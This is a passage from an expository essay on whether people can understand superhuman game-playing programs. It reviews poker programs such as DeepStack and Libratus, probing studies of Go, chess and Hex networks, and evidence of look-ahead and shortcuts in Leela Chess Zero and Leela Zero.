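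DeepStack beat this group of professionals, but that is weaker evidence that it was better than every human. Only the top three finishers received prizes, and Carnegie Mellon University, where Sandholm and Brown developed the rival program Libratus, objected that DeepStack had not faced top professionals. Sandholm and Brown added that nobody had published a result of DeepStack beating an earlier program. That criticism was fair, and Zarick and colleagues later tested a reconstruction of DeepStack against Slumbot, a strong program that looks up its whole strategy in a precomputed table. The reconstruction lost by 63 units per hand over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40, so the true difference could well be zero.

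### What a person can read

A reader can learn more from DeepStack than from a Go program in one respect. To choose an action with one hand, DeepStack has to compute what it would do with every other hand it could hold. A complete record of one decision therefore shows how often it would bet, call or fold with each hand, as well as each hand's expected value and the program's range.

Zarick and colleagues used DeepStack's match logs to report part of this information for its opening decision. When DeepStack acts first, it can hold any of 169 strategically different starting hands. It always played 159 of them. The other ten were weak hands of two different suits, each containing a two or a three. A person could quickly memorize these ten hands and predict almost every opening fold, so for this one decision DeepStack has something close to a human-readable model.

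The borderline hands in the table are harder to explain. DeepStack played nine-three 25% of the time, eight-three never, and seven-three 39% of the time. Seven-three might do better than eight-three because its two cards can form part of the same straight, but this doesn't explain why DeepStack sometimes played nine-three. The exact frequencies may not mean much. The reconstruction played these hands 9%, 1% and 23% of the time, and Supremus, a stronger program that Zarick and colleagues built on the same principles, always folded all three. Supremus also folded jack-two of different suits, a hand DeepStack always played. A student who memorized DeepStack's table would learn some accidents of the calculation along with the broad rule.

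The bluffing example provides a kind of explanation that AlphaGo's output lacks. If DeepStack bets the pot on the river with twice as many strong hands as weak ones, a player who knows the arithmetic can see why and apply the same reasoning to another hand. But the simple fractions hold only under the example's assumptions. On the flop, a weak hand can still become strong, a player can raise, and many hands are neither clearly winning nor clearly losing. The output then gives frequencies for 1,326 hands without showing what those hands have in common.

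Before the river, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, or betting half the pot, the whole pot or all its chips. So if it bet the pot, a reader can't conclude that a bet of 70% of the pot would have been worse.

On the flop, a reader tracing DeepStack's calculation soon reaches the neural network. Suppose the calculation favors a call because the turn network values one hand at 0.4 of the pot after the next card. The network outputs only that number, and the program has no further line of play that would explain it, as with AlphaGo's evaluation of a quiet opening position. On the river, a reader could trace such a value to the possible bets and the cards that win, even if there were too many lines to follow by hand.

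Programs can use the readable part of DeepStack's output even where people can't. Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack with local best response, a method that takes a program's action probabilities, computes its range after every bet, and looks for a profitable reply. The method won more than 3,000 units per hand against each of four older programs that had solved a simplified version of the game in advance, but lost at least 350 units per hand against DeepStack. It can expose a weak strategy without examining the inside of the network. However, it finds only some weaknesses, so its loss to DeepStack doesn't prove that DeepStack has none.

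### Where the networks go wrong

Moravčík and colleagues measured errors as fractions of the pot and report an average Huber loss of 0.026 for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network on situations not used in training. The flop network's loss on its training data was only 0.008, so it had partly memorized its much smaller set of examples. Huber loss grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones, so a loss of 0.026 does not mean that a typical value is wrong by 2.6% of the pot. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Hopner and Loza Mencía, 2018) reports a Huber loss of 0.0258 and a mean squared error of 0.0544 for one source of error. The square root of 0.0544 is 0.23, so if these values are also fractions of the pot, a Huber loss of about 0.026 corresponds to typical errors of almost a quarter of the pot, averaged over all hands,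 including those a player would rarely hold.

Part of the network's apparent error may be harmless. A poker situation can have several equilibria that give the same hand different values, and the network may have learned the values from one equilibrium while the training data contained those from another. This also makes a value harder to explain, because the hand may have no single correct value.

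All the hands in a cluster receive the same value, so a network that uses clusters cannot distinguish between them, even if its predictions are otherwise perfect. To test the effect, Hopner and Loza Mencía trained one network with DeepStack's type of clusters and another that received the probability of each of the 1,326 hands and a list of the public cards. On new situations, the clustered network's loss was 0.0102 when they compared clusters with clusters, but 0.0297 when they converted its output back into real hands. The network without clusters had a loss of 0.0143 on real hands. They had only 300,000 solved situations, compared with DeepStack's 10 million, so the size of the unclustered network's advantage might change with more data.

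The network without clusters is also slightly easier to read, because its inputs are cards and hands that a player can name. To learn what cluster 417 means, an engineer has to list the hands in it. Clustering, a simplification designed by humans, made the network's estimates worse, whereas hand-made inputs improved AlphaGo's play.

Supremus also used 1,000 clusters but had much lower errors than DeepStack, so the clusters were not the only problem. Its developers trained its networks on more situations and solved those situations more precisely.

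| Program | Turn network, loss on new situations | Flop network, loss on new situations | Result against Slumbot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 0.026 | 0.034 | None published |
| Reconstruction by Zarick and colleagues | 0.016 | 0.028 | −63 ± 40 |
| Supremus | 0.010 | 0.011 | +176 ± 44 |

Lower errors came with better results, as expected from the guarantee. But Supremus also considered more bet sizes and solved each situation more accurately, so the table can't show how much the networks contributed. Both studies compare a network's output with the right answer, but neither examines how the network's intermediate layers produce that output.

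### Libratus and Pluribus had no deep networks

Not all the winning poker programs relied on deep learning. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, by 0.147 big blinds per hand according to HPCwire's *CMU Paper Reveals Libratus Winning Poker Strategy* (2017). Boing Boing (2017) quotes a Wired report that Libratus did not use neural networks. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Pluribus also used no neural networks, and its strategy came entirely from CFR, according to Vitalab's *Superhuman AI For Multiplayer Poker* (2019).

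Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* describes a program with three components. The first groups similar hands and bet sizes, which reduces the game from 10^161 decision points to 10^12, and solves this smaller game with a form of CFR that samples parts of the game tree. The solution, called the blueprint, is detailed for the first two betting rounds and rough for the last two. When play reaches the third round, the second component solves the remaining game in finer detail, and does so again whenever the opponent bets. Overnight during the match, the third component picked bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, and computed replies to them.

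Pluribus also started from a blueprint, which it computed by playing six copies of itself against each other. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus followed this blueprint in the first betting round and then searched several moves ahead, but not to the end of the game.

Engineers know that each number in such a blueprint is the probability of a certain action with a certain group of hands after a certain series of bets. But reading through 10^12 decision points at one second each would take more than 30,000 years. Like Thompson's table of chess endings, the blueprint contains answers without the concepts that would summarize them. Sandholm and Brown say that people can manage only one or two bet sizes in a situation, while Libratus could carefully balance ten. A player who wanted to know why Libratus had bet would have received the same kinds of numbers that DeepStack provides,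 so removing the neural network does not produce an explanation. The size of the strategy and its deliberate randomness would make these programs hard to follow even without deep learning.

A programmer can make ranges readable by writing the rules by hand. *Playing the Player* (2025) describes a program that sorts hands into named categories of strength and uses a template for each action to raise or lower the probability of each category. In one example, an action "polarises" the opponent's range, meaning that the opponent now probably has either a very strong hand or a bluff, since a player with a medium hand would usually check. Any poker player can follow this reasoning and disagree with it. But the template is readable because a person wrote the concept into it, as Samuel did with the features of his checkers program, so it can't show whether a network trained on poker would learn the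 concept by itself.

### What researchers have found inside a poker network

One published study, *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), has looked for poker concepts in a network's activations, though not in DeepStack's. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to fill in missing parts of written records of six-player no-limit hold'em. The network had 87 million weights and used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict concepts from each layer's activations.

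The researchers first looked for hand rank, the type of hand the private and shared cards make, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add the activations, identified it in about 80% of cases. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, reached about 98%. They also looked for equity, a hand's chance of winning the pot, which they had estimated by simulation. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with these estimates, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

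Kamel and colleagues conclude that the network developed its own representation of the game. The evidence for this is weak. The network's input included the private cards in question and the shared cards, and comparing them is enough to work out the hand rank. A nonlinear probe may be able to learn that comparison itself, from activations that do little more than pass on the cards. If the probe did some of the comparing, that would explain the gap between 80% and 98%, and why both signals were strongest in the first layers and faded in later ones. Kamel and colleagues attribute the fading to compression, with later layers keeping only what helps to predict the text, which is also possible. They report no comparison with an untrained network, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

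The training games are another weakness. Simple programs generated all of the more than two million hands. They based their actions on simulated chances of winning and randomly chosen tendencies, such as how often to bluff, and did not adapt to each other. Straights and flushes were too rare in the data for the probes to cover them properly. Kamel and colleagues also did not test whether their network could play poker well, so even a convincing result would be weak evidence about superhuman play.

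The study also leaves out ranges, the most characteristic feature of poker. Equity is a single number, whereas a range gives a probability for every hand the opponent might hold and changes with every bet. Kamel and colleagues argue that a network that predicts poker records well should keep track of ranges. They propose looking for them with linear probes and then editing the activations to see whether the predicted actions change, but they do not report results for either test.

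These findings would not carry over to DeepStack anyway, because its networks receive both players' ranges as inputs, so finding ranges in their activations would reveal nothing new. It would be more informative to know whether the hidden layers represent something that is not explicit in the input, such as one player's range being polarized, and whether the estimated values depend on it. No published study appears to have tested this in DeepStack's own networks. Their size would not be an obstacle, since each has only a small fraction of the weights in the transformer that Kamel and colleagues probed. Zarick and colleagues have also shown that others can rebuild the networks.

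## Do Go networks represent the concepts that players use?

Researchers have looked for concepts more carefully in board games than in poker. They have examined a network from a superhuman Go program and the chess version of AlphaZero.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Go network represents cuts, which are moves that stop two enemy groups from connecting. She freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, and feeds it thousands of positions. For each position she records the activations z₁, …, zₙ of one layer and a label, which is 1 if the position contains a cut and 0 if it doesn't. She then trains a linear probe on these pairs. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

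p(cut) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b)).

Training changes only the probe's weights w and constant b. She then tests the probe on new positions and repeats the procedure for the other layers.

A common score for such a probe is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher number to a random position with the concept than to a random position without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

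A high probe score is weak evidence without controls. The stones on the board already determine whether there is a cut, so a layer can't add information about it, only put that information into a form that a simple probe can use. The researcher therefore trains a second probe on the raw board. If it does just as well, the network has not made the concept easier to read. Another control is to train a probe on an untrained network, because even random weights mix the input into many new numbers, some of which may help the probe. She can also train the probe to predict something irrelevant, such as random numbers, and if it succeeds, it is picking up something other than the concept.

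Researchers mostly keep the probe linear because a more powerful one could work out the concept by itself, as may have happened in the poker study by Kamel and colleagues. But a linear probe can miss concepts that the network does represent. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes did badly at recovering whether each square was empty, black or white, while small neural networks got the error down to 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which showed that the network represented the board in those terms rather than as black and white.

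Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network uses the information, since later layers might ignore it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the network's output changes accordingly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this test for the Othello network, whose predicted moves changed to fit the board represented in the altered activations. The test is harder to interpret when concepts depend on each other. In chess, for example, removing a queen that shields its king from attack also exposes the king. Altering the activations directly may produce a state that never occurs in play, which would make the results meaningless.

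### Thirty Go terms and four patterns

Chess programmers have written code that detects many chess concepts, but much of what Go players talk about has no precise definition. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) therefore takes most of its labels from human comments. These come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer project that ran from 1994 to 2016, in which higher-rated players reviewed games that others submitted. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 of these games, all on a 19 by 19 board, with 458,182 comments that have a median length of 14 words.

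They picked the 30 most frequent Go terms and labeled each position by whether its comment contained each term. As a control, they did the same for 60 other words, including "the", "looking" and "answer". They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly from the stones. An eye is an empty area that stones of one color completely surround, and a wall is a straight line of at least four adjacent stones of one color.

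Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur, 1 kyu on the Online Go Server. The other came from ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that the full program won all 20 of its games against top professionals, but it used search in those games, and Tomlin and colleagues probed only the network.

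They trained a separate probe for each term at each layer. The table gives some of the AUC scores, each from the layer where that term's probe did best.

| Term in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | An attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | A standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | A repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
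| Wall | A line of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | A surrounded empty area | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | A move that is too aggressive | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Cut | A move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Sente | The initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | Toward the center | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words. They were also easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design. Tomlin and colleagues did not make this second comparison for ELF OpenGo. The results show that the networks contain information related to what commentators write about, and that the imitation network gained at least some of it through training.

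A high score for a word need not show that the network represents the word's meaning. Pincers and joseki occur mostly in the opening, so a probe could predict those words fairly well just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. One of the control words, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, and in ELF OpenGo only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues think that such control words are predictable because they tend to occur with certain Go concepts. That is plausible, but it means that a probe can predict a word from the concepts that accompany it rather than from its meaning.

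The four patterns defined by rule scored far higher than the 30 terms, averaging 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70. The comments are probably the main reason for the gap, since reviewers seldom mention an eye that both players can see and often mention a threat that never appeared on the board.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 positions contain an eye, and that reviewers mention it in 40 of them. In the other 600 they use the word 12 times, perhaps to say that a group has no eye. Now take a detector that always knows whether there is an eye. It says yes in 40 of the 52 positions with the word and in 360 of the 948 without it. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between these two rates:

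0.5 + (40/52 − 360/948) / 2 ≈ 0.69.

A flawless detector would therefore score about as well as the average probe did. The results for cuts, eyes and walls support this explanation. Tomlin and colleagues found that probes detected these patterns in the stones almost perfectly but did much worse at predicting when a reviewer would mention them.

The concepts with clean labels, such as walls, are the least interesting because a few lines of code can detect them. The probes detected these rule-defined patterns best in early layers, close to the raw board. They predicted the words in comments best from middle and late layers, which suggests that these words depend on features that the network takes several steps to compute. Only the noisy labels are available for concepts such as influence and sente, and a score of 0.7 is compatible with either an excellent representation or a rather poor one.

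Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to detect. The rule marked a move as part of a ladder if it saved a group with one liberty and left it with exactly two, so the probe did not have to predict whether the group would ultimately escape. The imitation network often misplayed ladders, and its ladder probe also did worse than ELF OpenGo's. This suggests that the weak representation and weak play may be linked, though Tomlin and colleagues describe the misplayed ladders as an anecdotal observation. Researchers have separately studied whether a network can work out the result of a ladder, using another open-source program, Leela Zero.

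### What self-play programs rediscover

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training. Ladders are also hard for ELF OpenGo because, as Facebook AI (2019) explains, Monte Carlo tree search has to pick the right move at every step, while a person sees that every move is forced and quickly follows the ladder to the end. If the search picks the right move with a probability of 0.9 each time, it will follow a 30-move ladder correctly in only about 4% of its attempts.

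AlphaGo Zero learned corner play more easily. Starting from random moves, it found joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use, and later it preferred variations they had not known. Lovering, Forde and colleagues note in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) that AlphaZero also played joseki in training and then gave them up, presumably because it had found better moves. In chess, AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human openings by itself and played each of them often during training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

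AlphaGo Zero's games don't establish that it learned human concepts, although Silver and Hassabis describe its training as the accumulation of thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. Joseki are sequences in which neither side can easily do better, so any strong player is likely to find some of them, whatever concepts it has. Following Thompson's table of perfect endgame moves would likewise produce every standard winning maneuver, though the table contains no concepts. Facebook AI reports that ELF OpenGo's learning concentrated more on the later stages of the game than on the opening, the reverse of how people learn. This may be because late positions are closer to the result that the network learns to predict.

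### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used exact labels for many advanced concepts, which the Go study lacked. Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, evaluates positions with hand-written functions for king safety, threats, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and other features. McGrath and colleagues used these functions as concepts and added 116 of their own, for features such as forks and pins. They then probed all 20 layers of AlphaZero's chess network at many points in training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on large weights forced each probe to rely on only a small share of them.

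Probes for numerical concepts were scored by r², the share of the variation in the concept that a probe accounts for. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes on the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, up from very little early in training. Many other concepts also became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps onward, and a second training run gave similar results. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it cannot have learned these concepts from people.

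Probes predicted with high accuracy whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Their accuracy on checkmate threats rose from layer to layer. The difference in material between the two sides, however, was easiest to predict from an early layer of the trained network and much harder to predict from later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such information in an intermediate step and then drops it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

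Some concepts remained hard to predict everywhere. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a player's bishop, and many of the others also involved pawns. These concepts may be of little use to AlphaZero, but the penalty on weights could also be responsible, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe may need more activations to track them.

A probe's errors can be informative too. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all twelve extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays them out before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search doesn't do this in the same way, so its network has to account for them. These errors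 therefore probably reflect something real about AlphaZero that Stockfish's score leaves out.

To find out how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgment, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value network's output v from the concepts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + b),

where each c is the value of a concept and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns. With broader concepts, material became important after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000.

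Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, reached similar conclusions from the games. Before seeing the other results, he looked at random samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, that the one at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp, and that the next version improved mainly in king safety. His agreement with the formula is good evidence that these concepts describe real changes in how AlphaZero played. It does not show that the activations found by the probes caused those changes, because, as McGrath and colleagues say, their method measures only correlation.

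The chess results make it more likely that a Go network trained in the same way also represents human concepts, but they don't show which ones. The dominant concept in chess is material, which a program can count. The corresponding judgments in Go are about the strength of groups and the prospects of territory, and nobody has a function like Stockfish's to calculate them.

### Does the program use the concept?

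Lovering and colleagues used both probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex on a 9 by 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain across the board. One basic pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same color have two empty cells between them and either cell would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other, so the connection is safe.

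The test for each of nine concepts used 2,500 generated boards, some with the pattern and some with the same pieces scattered. In a control set, the cells were rearranged the same way on every board, which preserved the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. The probes did better on the original boards than on the rearranged ones.

The researchers then built positions in which the program would lose unless it responded correctly. In the test for the bridge, the opponent plays into one of the two cells and the program has to take the other. By the end of training, the program could use all seven patterns that help a player connect. It did less well with two kinds of useless cells, including dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. The program still made such useless moves in 25% of the tests, and its network also represented these concepts less clearly.

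This failure probably reflects the program's goal more than its ability. Its training rewarded winning and did not penalize wasted moves, so playing in a dead cell carried no penalty in a won position, just as losing ten points carried none for AlphaGo in a safely won game. The concept is useful to people because it helps them rule out moves, but even a correct concept can be of little use to a program.

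The program also began to pass the tests before the probes could find the concepts in its network. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the concepts first, and the network learned them afterward as it was trained to predict the search's choices. If Go programs learn in the same way, a program could handle a pattern correctly before its network represents it.

These tests come closer to showing that the program uses the concepts, but they do not fully show it. In every test position the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so the program could have passed by blocking the chain without recognizing the particular pattern, although its results differed somewhat between patterns. Lovering and colleagues also did not check whether the program went wrong on the same boards where it failed to represent the concept, and they did not alter its activations.

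### From a list of concepts to a move

A person can define a chess threat in code, train a probe and find where AlphaZero's chess network holds that information. For that network, Epstein was therefore too pessimistic about threats in general in expecting that nobody would recognize a "fork alert" among the features of a network such as MuZero's. The evidence for Go is weaker. Recent research of this kind has concentrated on chess, including the studies reviewed in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), and there appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that looks for players' terms in a Go network. Still, the results of Tomlin and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the view that a Go network contains nothing a player could name.

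But a human-readable model has to predict what the program will do, and a list of concepts doesn't. Suppose probes detect a possible cut, a wall and a probable ko in some position. Tomlin and colleagues' labels apply to the whole position, so the probes wouldn't show where the cut is. Even if they did, a player would still need to know whether the program would cut or strengthen the wall, which may depend on a group on the other side of the board. The formula for AlphaZero's evaluation does assign weights to concepts, but it uses the same weights in every position. A person who used it to choose moves would be scoring positions with a weighted sum, as Samuel's checkers program did.

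A direct test would be to describe each legal move only by the concepts that probes detect in the network after the move is played, train a simple model on these descriptions, and count how often it picks the network's top-ranked move in new positions. If it usually did, the concepts would amount to something like a readable model. If it did no better than a list of rules for beginners, the concepts would leave out most of what the network has learned.

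Existing evidence gives some reason to expect the second result in Go. The 30 terms' scores in Tomlin and colleagues' two networks had a correlation of 0.97, and their averages differed by only 0.02. Yet one network played like a good amateur, and the other came from a program that beat professionals 20 to 0. Search accounts for part of that difference in strength, and noisy comments may hide some differences between the networks. Still, the terms that reviewers use for amateur games seem to capture little of what makes the stronger network better. The rest may come from how it weighs familiar concepts against each other, or from concepts that players have no words for.

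## Does the network look ahead, or does it rely on shortcuts?

Walls, forks and king safety describe the current position, but strong play also depends on what will happen next. Programs normally use tree search to work that out, but some policy networks play very well without it. Such a network might compute the consequences of its moves internally, or it might only recognize patterns that usually accompany good moves.

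Whether the network looks ahead affects what a person could learn from its internals. If it does, it chooses a move by working out a line of play, which a player could follow if someone managed to extract it. A shortcut produces a move without working one out, and it fails in positions that only resemble the ones where it worked.

### A future move inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and without search it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what it stores at a particular square.

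They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network could solve but a smaller version could not. In one of these, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4 before it moves the knight.

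To test this, the researchers made an altered version of each position by changing a single square or moving a single piece. They picked changes that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network. Then they ran the full network on the original position, replacing its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. A sharp drop in the probability of the winning move means the network was using information stored at that square.

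The square of the player's next move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers found the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered one and the destinations of the two moves. Replacing the activations there lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

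A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each of which computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the player's next move to the square of the current one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

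A network that had only memorized "sacrifice on g6 if a rook can reach h4" would also need information from h4, but another of Jenner and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain that way. Some attention heads link each square to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach from it. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece that would land on the future square from carrying information out of that square, but left the link to the piece's current square intact. The network could still register that the rook might go to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move.

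A probe given the network's first move identified the destination of the player's next move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. Experiments that altered the network's activations show that it also uses this information. But the researchers chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and only those that the network solved. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the square the player had just moved to, as it does in a recapture. The results therefore show that look-ahead exists in this network, but they don't show how many of its ordinary moves depend on it.

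Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, counting each player's turn as one move, so the seventh is the first player's fourth. In most types of puzzle, changing the activations at the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move. Probes for the seventh move did poorly, though better than on an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the look-ahead. The mechanism also varied with the opponent's reply. The head in layer 12 was the most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but no single head mattered much when the reply went to another square.

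Cruz also tested 609 positions with an alternative line of play. Interfering with the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one continuation. A tree search still does far more, since it can examine thousands of positions and average the results.

### When the network drops the right answer

Fully understanding this look-ahead mechanism would not be enough to reliably predict the network's moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of each layer of the same network directly to the output stage to see what move it would make if it stopped there. In one puzzle, the network's choice changed from a queen move to greedy captures in the early layers, then to a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice appeared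 only in the final output.

In many other puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. Using a filter like that of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. In 97% of them, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose.

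The look-ahead mechanism still worked. The square of the player's next move influenced the output as before, and a probe could identify that move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network mostly replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety that dominates in the last layers.

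They tested the explanation by shifting the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network then solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same shift recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but with the shift the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The shift may therefore work partly by making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

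The last layer still makes the network stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network had an Elo rating of 2,268, and the version without the last layer had a rating of 1,670. Preferring safe moves is a shortcut that presumably works in most games. To understand even one network, then, a person would have to know both the line of play it has computed and the shortcuts that can outweigh it.

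### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Ladders in Go seem to require look-ahead, because a distant stone can decide them. AlphaGo's networks received the ladder's outcome as an input, but Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, has no such input. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) investigated how Leela Zero's network judges ladders without search.

Du generated 50 pairs of boards with a ladder in progress and the attacker to move. One board in each pair had a ladder breaker, a defending stone in the ladder's path that lets the defender escape. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so it could tell the difference.

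Each of Leela Zero's 40 layers has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 by 19 grid of activations. Du ran the network on a board without a breaker and replaced some activations with the activations from the matching board with a breaker. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in all, produced 79.9% of the full difference in the log probability of the ladder move. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

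Channel 118 also distinguished the two boards by layer 4, which is about as early as the network could. Information can travel only two points per layer in each direction, so in Du's example it needs at least four layers to get from the breaker to the start of the ladder. A ladder takes two moves by each player to advance one point diagonally, so a network that followed it move by move would have to work through eight moves in each layer. It seems more likely that the network checks for a stone on the diagonal.

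Another test fits this interpretation. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel detects something about distant stones, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder itself. A person who understands ladders needs only one rule for every direction and length, but the network has separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, and it judged ladders much less well when they started out shorter or longer than usual.

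Checking the diagonal is still sensible. People do it too, and for a simple ladder it gives the same answer as playing out every move. Du's result is therefore evidence of a shortcut in a Go network, but the shortcut captures a real fact about the game.

Du also predicted an oddity in the network's behavior from its weights. Leela Zero stores information about passing mainly along the top edge of the board, but activations in the third row from the bottom also contribute. Du concluded that the network should be more likely to pass when the best moves are in that row. In such a position, the network was two to three times more likely to pass than in the same position rotated other ways, even though rotating the board makes no difference in Go. The example is artificial, but it shows that people can sometimes predict what a Go network will do from its internals.

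### Unfamiliar starting positions and rules

Shortcuts should work less well in positions unlike those in training. Chess960 provides such positions by randomizing the order of the pieces behind the pawns. This makes memorized openings useless, but a player can still work out the consequences of moves.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DeepMind chess network that plays without search is rated 2750 in standard chess but plays "closer to amateur level" in Chess960. The paper cites earlier work for this and gives no Chess960 rating, so the size of the drop is unclear. The network learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play, so it may generalize differently from AlphaZero or KataGo.

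One experiment tested whether probes for six chess concepts, such as control of the center, still worked in Chess960. Probes trained only on standard positions lost between 1 and 12 percentage points of accuracy on 240 Chess960 positions, less than the 10–20% given in the paper's abstract. This drop is weak evidence that the network had memorized patterns instead of learning concepts, because the probes may have failed to carry over even if the network's representation of the concepts did.

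The drop in playing strength is more relevant to Lake and colleagues' argument that people can adapt at once to a changed version of Go, while AlphaGo would need retraining. Chess960 changes the game much less than a new set of rules would. A grandmaster also loses the benefit of memorized openings, but does not have to relearn chess.

One informal test in Go changes the number of points that White receives for moving second. Leela Zero trained only with 7.5 points, but a user can simulate a smaller bonus by setting its input to a value between those for receiving and giving the points. David Wu, KataGo's developer, recalls in a comment on Du's study that many of the smaller networks responded fairly sensibly, while some later and larger ones gave nonsensical results. If he remembers correctly, greater strength at the standard game did not make a network better at adapting to even this small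 change, which a human player could handle by recalculating the score.

### KataGo and the circular groups

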